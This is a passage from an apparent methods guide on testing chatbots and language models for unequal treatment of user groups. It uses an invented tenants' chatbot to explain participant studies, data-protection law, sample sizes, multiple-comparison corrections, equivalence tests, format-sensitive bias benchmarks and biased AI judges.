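An earlier draft of the same paper had reported a substantial disparity, and the mistake behind it is easy to repeat. The researchers had taken the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores and divided it by the typical gap between two runs of an identical input. The result was about 2.4, which seemed to mean that names mattered far more than chance. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the ratio of the two expected gaps is

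$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

where *R<sub>k</sub>* is the gap between the highest and lowest of *k* scores. Nearly all of the 2.4 would have appeared if the models had ignored the names completely.

The caseworker would face the same problem if she compared six first languages and reported the one with the worst results, because one language will come last by chance even if the chatbot treats them all alike. If she sent the same questions for all six groups, she can shuffle the language labels among the replies to each question a few thousand times and see how far the bottom group usually trails. If Vietnamese speakers trail by 6 points and the bottom group in the shuffled data often trails by 5 or 6 (invented figures), she has no evidence yet that the chatbot serves Vietnamese speakers worse.

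## Running studies with people from the groups concerned

The tests described so far rate what a system writes. Whether a tenant appeals in time also depends on how she phrases her question, whether she notices that the reply lacks a deadline, and whether she understands the reply well enough to act on it. Testers can learn these things only by watching people from the groups concerned use the system.

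### What simulated users leave out

Developers often save money by having a language model play the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested how well this works in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). They asked people in four countries to solve shopping problems, such as returning a delivered item, by chatting with a customer service agent built on GPT-4o. Each person received four problems from a pool of 18 and wrote to the agent in their own words. Software then checked whether the shop's final records were correct and whether the agent had provided all the required information.

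The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English and in 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American English. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. Among younger participants, success rates didn't differ significantly between countries.

A tester using simulated customers would have had little warning of this. The agent's success rate with them differed from its rate with real people at each level of difficulty, by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Simulated customers were also more polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each type of customer and traced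 62% of the real failures, but only 40% of the simulated ones, to the customer alone. Those failures still matter, because real customers do misread instructions and leave out details, and a useful agent has to cope with that.

Real users can also recover from a bad first reply. Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent requests get worse answers, but they tested only the first reply and did not establish whether users can get equally good answers by asking again. They argue that the extra messages are a burden in themselves, and researchers can count those messages in a study with participants.

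The shopping experiment had no group that did the tasks without AI. Black participants might also have had less success with a web form, so the results show that the two groups fared differently with this agent but not how much of the difference the agent caused.

### Designing the tenants' study

The caseworker wants to know whether the invented tenants' chatbot helps non-native speakers as much as it helps native speakers. She needs enough people from both groups, but researchers often screen out the group she is most worried about. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) admitted only native English speakers living in the United States, so that first language wouldn't complicate the results. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) aimed for equal numbers of native and non-native speakers among graduate students and ended up with 21 and 15. Online recruitment platforms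 are a poor source of people still learning English, because those who earn money on an English-language website usually read English well, so she recruits through the charity, libraries and language schools.

The researcher gives all participants the same goal but lets them write their own prompts. Each participant gets a realistic eviction notice and has 20 minutes to find out from the chatbot how to stay in the flat. She explains the situation in the participant's first language, because an English explanation would supply phrases that people could copy into the chatbot. The notice is in English, as a real one would be.

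A random draw within each language group decides who may use the chatbot and who gets only the city's housing web pages. If participants could choose, the most confident computer users might all pick the chatbot. But some people without access may secretly use another chatbot. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) dropped 26 of its 1,045 recruits because they admitted using AI to complete the experiment, and others may have used it without admitting it. The caseworker can prevent most of this by holding the sessions in the charity's office.

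At the end, each participant fills in an appeal form and writes down the date by which it must arrive. Participants then rate how respectfully the chatbot or website treated them and how sure they are of their answer. Housing advisers mark the forms without knowing who used the chatbot. Comparing the marks with participants' confidence is useful because a tenant who is certain of a wrong date is in more danger than one who knows she needs help.

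| Correct form and date (invented figures) | Web pages only | Chatbot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Non-native speakers | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The key quantity is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$(p_{\text{native, chatbot}} - p_{\text{native, web}}) - (p_{\text{non-native, chatbot}} - p_{\text{non-native, web}})$$

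Each *p* is the share of people who got the form and date right, so the interaction is 25 − 10 = 15 points. A tester who studied only chatbot users would have found a 30-point gap and blamed the chatbot for all of it, although half exists without the chatbot. A tester who studied only non-native speakers would have reported a 10-point gain and missed that the chatbot doubled the gap. The same design can also compare the current chatbot with a new version, such as one that asks a question whenever a message is unclear.

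The caseworker must count everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, even people who barely used the chatbot. Suppose 100 non-native speakers get access and 40 give up after one reply. If 10 of those 40 and 35 of the other 60 get the form and date right, the success rate is 45%. Leaving out the 40 who gave up would raise it to 58%, because 30 of them didn't get both right.

### Writing help that pulls people towards one style

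Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. They randomly assigned people to write unaided or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

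| Average time per task | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278.4 seconds | 179.6 seconds | 98.8 seconds |
| Americans | 232.0 seconds | 161.1 seconds | 70.9 seconds |

Indians saved about 28 seconds more per task than Americans, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, based on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. At a given writing speed, accepting more suggestions lowers this score, and Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans. In an invented example, two people both write 0.4 words per second. One accepts two suggestions and scores 0.2, while the other accepts four and scores 0.1, even if the suggestions saved them equal time.

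Indians also edited suggestions in a slightly larger share of their tasks, 63.5% compared with 59.4%, which could mean extra work. But the researchers tested this gap by resampling their data 100 times for each group and treating the resamples as if they were new observations. With enough resamples, almost any gap would look significant.

The evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote is stronger. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell Indian from American emails was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote unaided and 60% when they had suggestions. Indians moved closer to Americans' unaided style than Americans did to Indians', though both effects were small. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas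 first for a festival. One Indian who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had suggestions wrote about lights, sweets and family gatherings. A tester who measured only time would have found no inequality and missed this loss of cultural detail.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, tested whether AI drafts can make people's emails more polite as well as blunter. In the experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, one blunt and one full of apologies and polite phrases. The researchers counted these softening phrases per 100 words. Compared with their unaided emails, Japanese participants used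 3.70 fewer with the blunt draft and 0.23 more with the polite one. Americans used 0.53 fewer with the blunt draft and 4.90 more with the polite one.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft changes people's style most when it clashes with their culture. This is true but almost inevitable, because text from the drafts made up 87% to 95% of the average email, and people who send a draft nearly unchanged will depart furthest from their own style when the draft is least like it. The researchers also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, and they didn't measure whether a supervisor would mind. The finding that people barely edit a draft in the wrong style is more informative, since it suggests that developers can't rely on users to correct the style.

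The experiment also shows how uneven use can distort a comparison. The researchers analysed only people who had opened both drafts, as 96.6% of the Japanese participants and 64.0% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who opened neither said they wanted to express their own feelings or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The results therefore describe Americans willing to let AI draft an email to their boss, and the average effect on all Americans would probably be smaller.

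### When the same error hurts one group more

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm. Earlier research, including *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive*, found that African Americans felt othered when speech recognition failed them, and that the errors made them think about their race. But Black users also encountered more errors than white users, so researchers needed an experiment to test whether the same errors would affect both groups in the same way.

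*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) studied 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. They were told they were helping to improve a new assistant, but a researcher on a video call was playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice. Half the participants, chosen at random, heard the assistant get 5 of 14 requests wrong, for instance by playing Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. The other half heard it get one wrong rather than none, because people in pilot sessions had doubted that a perfect assistant was real.

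| Average rating of the assistant | Few errors | Many errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 | −0.84 |
| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 | +0.29 |

The rise among white participants could be chance, but the fall among Black participants was statistically significant. Black participants who heard many errors were also more self-conscious and had worse moods and lower self-esteem than those who heard one. White participants' responses barely changed on most measures. Wenzel and colleagues argue that being misunderstood reminds Black users of a stereotype about how they speak, while white users can blame a faulty machine.

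Speech recognition has changed since 2023, but the researchers scripted the errors, so their result concerns people's reactions more than the technology of the time. The result covers only the minutes after one session, in a sample with an average age under 26. The high error rate is also less realistic than it sounds, because the researchers took it from a finding that commercial systems misheard 35% of the words spoken by Black Americans, not that they failed 35% of their requests.

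In the tenants' study, researchers could also count who tries again after the chatbot misunderstands them. A native speaker may just try again, while a learner may decide that her English is too poor and close the window.

Participants can also show which errors matter to them. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues studied software that finds objects in photographs. Earlier researchers had treated it as a stereotype when such software wrongly found forks and spoons in pictures of women, or keyboards in pictures of men. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans which of 80 objects people associate with women or men. Only 13 of the objects, including handbags and trucks, seemed stereotypical to more than half of the participants, and nobody saw a stereotype in keyboards or spoons.

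The researchers then randomly assigned 600 people to see search results with different errors. Some saw errors that followed a stereotype, such as an oven wrongly detected in pictures of women. Others saw the same error in pictures of men, or an error that involved no stereotype, such as a wrongly detected bowl. The type of error had no significant effect on people's beliefs about women, their attitudes or how they later labelled pictures. One page of results may be too little to change anyone's mind, so we can conclude little from this about the effects of years of exposure.

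However, people did report feeling harmed. When 100 participants rated the harm of errors from 0 to 9, women rated the stereotyped errors 1.06 points more harmful than the neutral ones, while men's ratings differed by only 0.18, which could be due to chance. In a larger study of 300 people, women rated errors that followed a stereotype 0.25 points more harmful than errors that reversed one. Men rated the reversed errors 0.34 points more harmful, especially errors involving items such as lipstick. The difference nearly vanished when averaged over all participants.

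Wang and colleagues suspect that some men's reactions reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and they argue that developers should give such reactions less weight. That position is defensible, but the experiment didn't measure either motive. Discounting some reports of harm is a moral judgement, and developers should make it before seeing the results, just as they should set a threshold in advance.

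### What twenty-five interviews can add

Interviews can reveal harms that an experiment's designers didn't think to measure. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men for about an hour each. The researchers showed them stories that ChatGPT had written in early 2024 about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person" buying a car, going through college or applying for jobs.

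ChatGPT's stories portrayed non-binary characters as resilient and authentic, which a program that scores positive words would rate favourably. But several non-binary and transgender participants found the stories condescending because they kept returning to the character's gender. One objected that ChatGPT was "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Another noticed that no character was transgender unless the prompt asked for one. Some men also noticed the focus on identity, but two saw nothing wrong with the stories about non-binary people.

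Participants also described their own experiences as users. One, who had an androgynous first name, said ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names. A counterfactual test that compares typical men's and women's names would not have found this. A tester can now check for it by sending a few hundred requests with androgynous names and counting how often the replies change them.

Nine people are too few to show how common such problems are. The interviewers also asked directly whether a story made assumptions about gender or could offend, which may have prompted complaints. But one clear account is enough to show that a problem is worth testing for. The caseworker could interview eight or ten non-native speakers before her experiment and use what they tell her to write the survey. She could also interview some participants afterwards to find out why they gave up.

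It matters who takes part in such interviews. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Black participants immediately recognised the stereotype behind questions such as why Black people like watermelon, while non-Black participants often took these questions for innocent curiosity.

### Asking people who they are

Testers need to know which group each participant belongs to, but answer options and selection rules can exclude people. Wenzel and colleagues let people tick several races, then invited only those who had ticked just Black or just white. The recruitment platform used by Wang and colleagues offered only "male" and "female". Agarwal and colleagues kept only people who had spent their whole lives in the country where they were born. Such rules make comparisons cleaner, but the results don't cover migrants or people with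 mixed backgrounds.

It is better to let people choose several options, describe themselves in their own words or decline to answer. "Native speaker" can also be unclear, because someone who spoke Polish at home and English at school may not know which box to tick. The caseworker can ask which languages participants use, when they began to learn English and how comfortable they are reading an official letter. The last answer may predict trouble with the chatbot better than the label does. She should save the questions she doesn't need for recruitment until after the task, as Agarwal and colleagues did, so that the questions don't influence how people behave during it.

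Even a large representative sample contains few members of small groups. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 American adults chat with language models and judge how masculine or feminine the models seemed. Only 19 participants identified as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, which the researchers considered too few for a statistical comparison, so they reported some of those participants' comments instead. A tester who wants figures for a small group has to recruit its members separately, which can be slow. Gaba and colleagues tried university mailing lists, Slack and X, and still had to find three of their nine non-binary and transgender participants through a paid service.

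Merging small groups increases the sample size but can hide differences. Gaba and colleagues put non-binary and transgender people into one category, although a transgender man and a non-binary person may object to different things. Averages can also hide differences where groups overlap, such as by race and age. In the shopping experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the dialect gap was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34, 12 points among those aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. An average over all ages hides how badly the agent served older Black participants. There were only 22 people in that group, so the 19-point figure isn't a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to recruit more of them.

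### Consent, pay and distress

Participants should know beforehand what they will do, what the researchers will record and that they can stop. Wenzel and colleagues couldn't tell participants that the errors were deliberate, since people who knew would hardly have taken them personally. Such deception needs approval from an ethics board, a research question that can't be answered without it, and a full explanation afterwards. The tenants' study needs no deception, because the caseworker can say openly that she is comparing two ways of getting housing advice.

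A flat fee can pay one group less per hour than another for the same work. Agarwal and colleagues paid everyone $2. At the average speeds in the table, Indians without suggestions took about 18.5 minutes to finish the four writing tasks and so earned roughly $6.50 an hour, while Americans with suggestions took under 11 minutes and earned about $11 an hour. These rates don't count the time spent on the final survey. Fadaei and colleagues paid £6.12 an hour, and Wang and colleagues paid $15. The caseworker expects learners to take longer, so she bases the fee on how long the slowest participants in a pilot session take.

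In a study of how a chatbot answers questions about eviction, some participants may be facing eviction themselves. The researcher uses an invented notice, tells people the subject when she invites them, and pays them in full even if they leave early. A housing adviser stays nearby. Before anyone goes home, the adviser explains the correct rule and deadline, because some participants will have got a wrong date from the chatbot and might later rely on it.

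### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain sensitive personal data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Gender and first language aren't listed, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data also count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal one of the listed characteristics. A first language combined with a country of birth may well reveal someone's ethnic origin.

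For a study with volunteers, the most obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent is valid only if people are free to refuse, and tenants may fear that refusing a city's request will affect their housing. The charity or a university is therefore better placed to run the study. Another exception covers scientific research where EU or national law permits it and sets safeguards.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

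High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess who qualifies for public benefits. A chatbot that only explains housing law probably isn't high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not help the city. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Anyone who wants to rely on it should check the current wording of the Act rather than the 2024 text. The caseworker can avoid the question of whether it applies by relying on consent and collecting little data. She stores each participant's language group under a code number, keeps the names in a separate file and deletes that file once she has paid everyone.

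## Sample size, false alarms and unreliable judges

The caseworker now has to plan a counterfactual test, which can produce thousands of replies in a day, and a study with participants, who may take weeks to recruit. She needs enough data for each experiment to tell a real gap from random variation in the chatbot's replies. She also needs scores that are equally reliable for both groups.

### How many replies a test needs

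Suppose the invented tenants' chatbot refuses 2% of native speakers' questions and 3% of non-native speakers'. A test can report a gap that doesn't exist, and testers usually accept a 5% chance of this (the significance level). It can also miss a gap that does exist, so testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power). If all replies are independent, each group needs

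$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

replies. Here *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. The result is 7.85 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,820 replies per group. With only 100 per group, the caseworker would expect two refusals in one and three in the other. Smaller gaps quickly become expensive to detect, and telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 replies per group.

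The same reasoning applies to people. With 100 people in each of its four groups, the tenants' study would have had only about one chance in three of detecting the invented 15-point difference between what native and non-native speakers gained from the chatbot. To detect it reliably, the study would need about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,300 in total. A charity that can't recruit that many should work out beforehand how small a difference its study could reliably detect. With 100 people per group, that is about 27 points.

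### Ten replies to one prompt

The caseworker might try to reach 3,820 replies by sending 382 questions ten times each. If the chatbot always refuses certain questions and never refuses the rest, nine of every ten replies add no information. If every question has the same 2% chance of a refusal, each repeat is as informative as a new question. Most systems fall between these two cases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example from MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions that each appear in ten languages. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, was 0.86 percentage points when he treated all 2,500 answers as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the ten versions of each question. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independent answers. Such mistakes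 seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found standard errors 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations of language models.

Sending the same questions on behalf of both groups helps a great deal, because the tester can then compare the two groups' replies question by question. Miller's formula for the number of questions shows why:

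$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

*δ* is the gap to detect, and *K* is the number of replies per question for each group. The two *σ*² terms measure the random variation among replies to one question, and *ω*² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question. If some questions are likely to get a refusal whoever asks them, this affects both groups and adds little to *ω*².

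The table applies this to refusal rates of 2% and 3%. It assumes that half of the variance in refusals comes from differences between questions and half from chance, and that the two groups' chances of a refusal have a correlation of 0.9 across questions.

| Design (invented assumptions) | Questions | Replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each group, one reply to each | 3,820 per group | 3,820 |
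| Different questions for each group, ten replies to each | 2,100 per group | 21,000 |
| Same questions for both groups, one reply to each | 2,140 in all | 2,140 |
| Same questions for both groups, ten replies to each | 415 in all | 4,150 |

Repeating questions is wasteful when the groups get different questions, but when they get the same questions, repetition lets the caseworker manage with 415, which matters if housing advisers have to write them. She must still analyse the results as 415 gaps between the groups, one per question, rather than as 4,150 separate pairs of replies.

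Turning off random sampling isn't a reliable way to reduce variance, because it can make scores differ more between questions. A question that the model answered correctly 60% of the time may then always get the right answer, and one at 40% may never get it. Collecting more replies per question can't remove this variance between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

### Names are a sample too

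A test that uses three women's names and three men's names has a sample of six names, however many replies it collects, because more replies won't average out the associations that each name carries. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) sent each model a start-up's pitch 5,400 times while varying the founder. Each of six origins, such as French or Kurdish, had 900 replies, but these came from only six names, which the paper lists as a limitation.

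When both groups get the same questions, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{names}}}{m} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{N}$$

with *m* names per group, *n* questions and *N* replies per group. Collecting more replies reduces only the last term. Suppose that names within a group typically differ by 0.10 points in average helpfulness, for reasons unrelated to the group (an invented figure). With three names per group, the standard error of the gap can't fall below 0.08, so a gap of 0.16 could easily be chance. With 40 names per group, the limit is about 0.02.

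The questions are also a sample of what users might ask. To calculate a margin of error, a tester can draw new sets of questions and names at random from those in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on the particular questions and names. Three names are too few for this method to work well.

### False alarms among many comparisons

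OpenAI's study of names covered 66 tasks. If a tester checked each task separately at the 5% level and names had no effect on any of them, about three (66 × 0.05 = 3.3) would show a significant gap. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 97% if the tasks were independent. If the tester published only those three results, readers could mistake them for evidence that names had an effect.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 66 tests, a gap counts only if its p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if no real gap exists) is below 0.05 ÷ 66, or 0.00076. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling 2% from 3% now takes about 8,600 independent replies per group for every task.

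The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings, usually to 5%. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is *k* × 0.05 ÷ 66 for the p-value at rank *k*. She then reports every task up to the last rank at which the p-value is below its limit.

| Rank | p-value (invented) | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
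|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00076 | 0.00076 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.00076 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.00076 | 0.00227 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 0.00076 | 0.00303 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.00076 | 0.00379 |

If no later p-value meets its limit, Bonferroni leaves one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini-Hochberg, the more lenient method, suits a developer who wants a list of tasks to investigate. Bonferroni is better for someone about to accuse a company of discrimination based on a single task. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python tool that applies Benjamini-Hochberg or a slightly less strict variant of Bonferroni, handles grouped questions and calculates sample sizes.

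Neither method determines which tests to count. Morla and colleagues were left with four significant results from 34 tests of AI decisions. They had originally planned to count every test they ran, which would have left six, but they changed the rule because some of the tests reused the same data. A version of the correction that allows for any kind of dependence between tests left three. They reported all three counts, as anyone who changes an analysis plan should.

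### Showing that two groups get equal treatment

Suppose the caseworker collects 300 independent replies per group and finds six refusals for native speakers and nine for non-native speakers. The gap is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the chatbot treats both groups equally. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.5 percentage points in favour of non-native speakers to 3.5 percentage points against them. The true refusal rate for non-native speakers could be more than double that for native speakers.

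*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing medical software, points out that a non-significant result can mean either that no gap exists or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. For example, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a language model disagreed with some groups' labels more often than with others'. None of its 21 tests was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Yet on one dataset, the model disagreed with 38% of Black participants' labels, compared with 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups.

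Evidence of equality comes from an equivalence test, for which the tester must fix a margin *Δ* in advance. She concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

$$-\Delta < \text{gap} - 1.645 \times SE \quad\text{and}\quad \text{gap} + 1.645 \times SE < \Delta$$

*SE* is the standard error of the gap. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The margin is 0.20 because the city had decided that a helpfulness gap of that size would matter.

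| Gap (invented) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | No | Too little data to decide |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | A real gap, but too small to matter |
| 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Yes | A real gap that may or may not matter |
| 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Yes | A gap large enough to matter |

A tester who reported only statistical significance would pass the chatbot in the first row and fail it in the second, although the second row gives much stronger evidence of fair treatment.

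*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from the opposite question, whether a gap in the harmful direction exceeds an allowed limit. The two approaches place the burden of proof differently. A regulator that wants to fine a company should have to show that the gap exceeds the limit, while a company that advertises equal service should have to show that the gap is within it. If the data support neither conclusion, both need more data.

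Showing that a chatbot treats two groups equally takes a large sample. If both refusal rates are really 2%, a test needs about 3,400 independent replies per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than one percentage point. If the true gap is half a point, it needs nearly 11,000. Even a one-point margin is generous here, because a chatbot could pass while refusing one group almost 50% more often than the other.

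### Fairness scores that change with the format

A large sample won't help if the score depends on how the tester lays out the question. In May 2026, Tang and colleagues at Stanford University tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two fairness benchmarks: BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions, and the difference-awareness questions by Wang, Phan and colleagues. They used 22 harmless variations of the prompt format, combining 11 ways of presenting the answer options with two orders (answer first or reasons first), and ran each variation five times.

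For every model and category of question, they calculated

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between formats}}{\text{variation between formats} + \text{variation between repeat runs}}$$

The medians were 55% and 61% for BBQ's two scores, 90% for difference awareness and 85% for contextual awareness. Format therefore made much more difference than rerunning the test did.

Each calculation held the model and the questions constant, so the percentages don't show that format matters more than either. They also don't measure how large the changes were. If scores on BBQ's scale of −1 to 1 typically varied by 0.01 between formats and by 0.005 between runs (invented figures), format would account for 80% of the variance, but the differences would be too small to change anyone's opinion of the model. With 22 formats and five runs of each, the formula gives about 19% on average even when format has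 no effect.

In the study, scores for GLM 4.7 Flash, an open Chinese model, differed up to 57-fold within one category, and some changed sign. The 57-fold difference was between +0.122 and −0.002 on questions about physical appearance. The ratio is so large because −0.002 is close to zero, and that score means almost no bias rather than bias in the opposite direction. The difference of 0.124 is still large enough to matter, because the model looks biased in one format and fair in another. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of the extreme BBQ scores listed in the study changed sign.

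The difference-awareness results are harder to dismiss. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.26 and 0.55 depending on the format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 0.34 and 0.58. In the rankings that Tang and colleagues plotted, models often moved from top to bottom. A tester who uses a fixed question set should therefore sample several formats as well and report the range of scores.

Tang and colleagues propose replacing such scores with a conversational test. Two copies of the same model discuss a benchmark question. One copy has an assigned identity, such as "You are a Black physician", and the other has none. When the copies disagree, the researchers record how often each adopts the other's answer in the next round, then compare these rates between identities, such as a Black and a white physician.

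They ran 8 million such conversations with eight open models. In six combinations of model and identity, the copy with a disadvantaged identity (Black, older or female) was significantly more stubborn than its counterpart on all three benchmarks. These effects are unlikely to be due to chance because they appeared on all three benchmarks, but they came mostly from two model families. When the researchers instead revealed the identity to the other copy, only three group comparisons held up on all three benchmarks, and all three involved GLM 4.7 Flash.

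This test doesn't solve the problem the researchers identified. They used a single format throughout, arguing that any effect of format would cancel out because it applies equally to both identities. But the effect cancels out only if the format changes the results for both identities in the same way. BBQ's score is also a comparison, between answers that follow a stereotype and answers that go against it, and format still changed it. Running the conversations in several formats would have shown whether their results are more stable than BBQ's. The test also measures how firmly a model holds its position while playing a role, which is very different from measuring whether a tenant gets the right form.

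Different bias tests can also rank the same models differently. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on nationality bias using three measures: accuracy on BBQ, an AI judge's ratings of replies to loaded questions, and how much the positivity of a reply shifted when only the nationality changed. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on the positivity test, while Mistral Large did well only on BBQ.

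One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to all the guests at a party and asks who is a rude guest. Llama answered "not answerable", which BBQ counts as an error, while Mistral named the British friend. Such caution lowers a model's score on BBQ and may raise it on the other tests. The judge was a larger Llama model, which may have favoured other Llama models. With only five models, the study can't show how often such tests disagree, but the BBQ question shows why they might. A tester who wants to know whether tenants get worse answers should measure that directly, since a good rank on a general bias test could just reflect caution.

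### How an AI judge can invent a gap

Few testers can pay people to read 8,000 replies, so most use an AI judge. Suppose the tenants' chatbot is condescending in 3% of its replies to each group. The judge flags 80% of the condescending replies in both groups (its sensitivity). Its specificity, the share of acceptable replies it does not flag, is 98% for native speakers but 96% for non-native speakers. This could happen if the chatbot uses simpler words with non-native speakers and the judge sometimes mistakes simple wording for condescension.

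| Out of 10,000 replies to each group (invented figures) | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Condescending | 300 | 300 |
| Condescending, and the judge flags it | 240 | 240 |
| Acceptable, but the judge flags it | 194 | 388 |
| Total flagged | 434 (4.3%) | 628 (6.3%) |

In general, if the true rate is *p*, the judge reports

$$\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

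The judge is right about more than 95% of the replies in each group, yet it reports a rate of 4.3% for one and 6.3% for the other. A larger sample makes this false gap more likely to be statistically significant. With about 2,100 independent replies per group, a test would have an 80% chance of finding it significant. Equal error rates would instead make any real gap look smaller, by 22% if the judge had 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity for both groups.

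Several studies suggest that judges make more mistakes with some kinds of language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges perform better on European languages than on African ones. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges typically agreed with people on more than 85% of replies but did notably worse in Igbo, a Nigerian language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models, the scoring programs developers use in training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English. OpenAI's judge agreed with people much more closely about gender than about Hispanic names.

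*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a measured gap can depend on the scorer, although it compares prompts rather than groups of users. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer checked how often they made false claims after different follow-up messages. Overall, the scorer did well, with 0.916 on F1, a common measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. But the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the message. With only 48 replies per message, those differences could be chance. In one comparison of 300 matched cases, the scorer found a gap of 9.3 points, while a second rater found a gap of 2.3 points, which could be chance. The second rater was also a language model, so the study doesn't show which scorer was right.

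Even a highly accurate annotator can distort a comparison between groups if its errors fall mainly on one of them. In a simulated drug trial in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the true effect was 1.0. An annotator who made errors at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with higher accuracy, who each undercounted side effects in only one of the trial's groups, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

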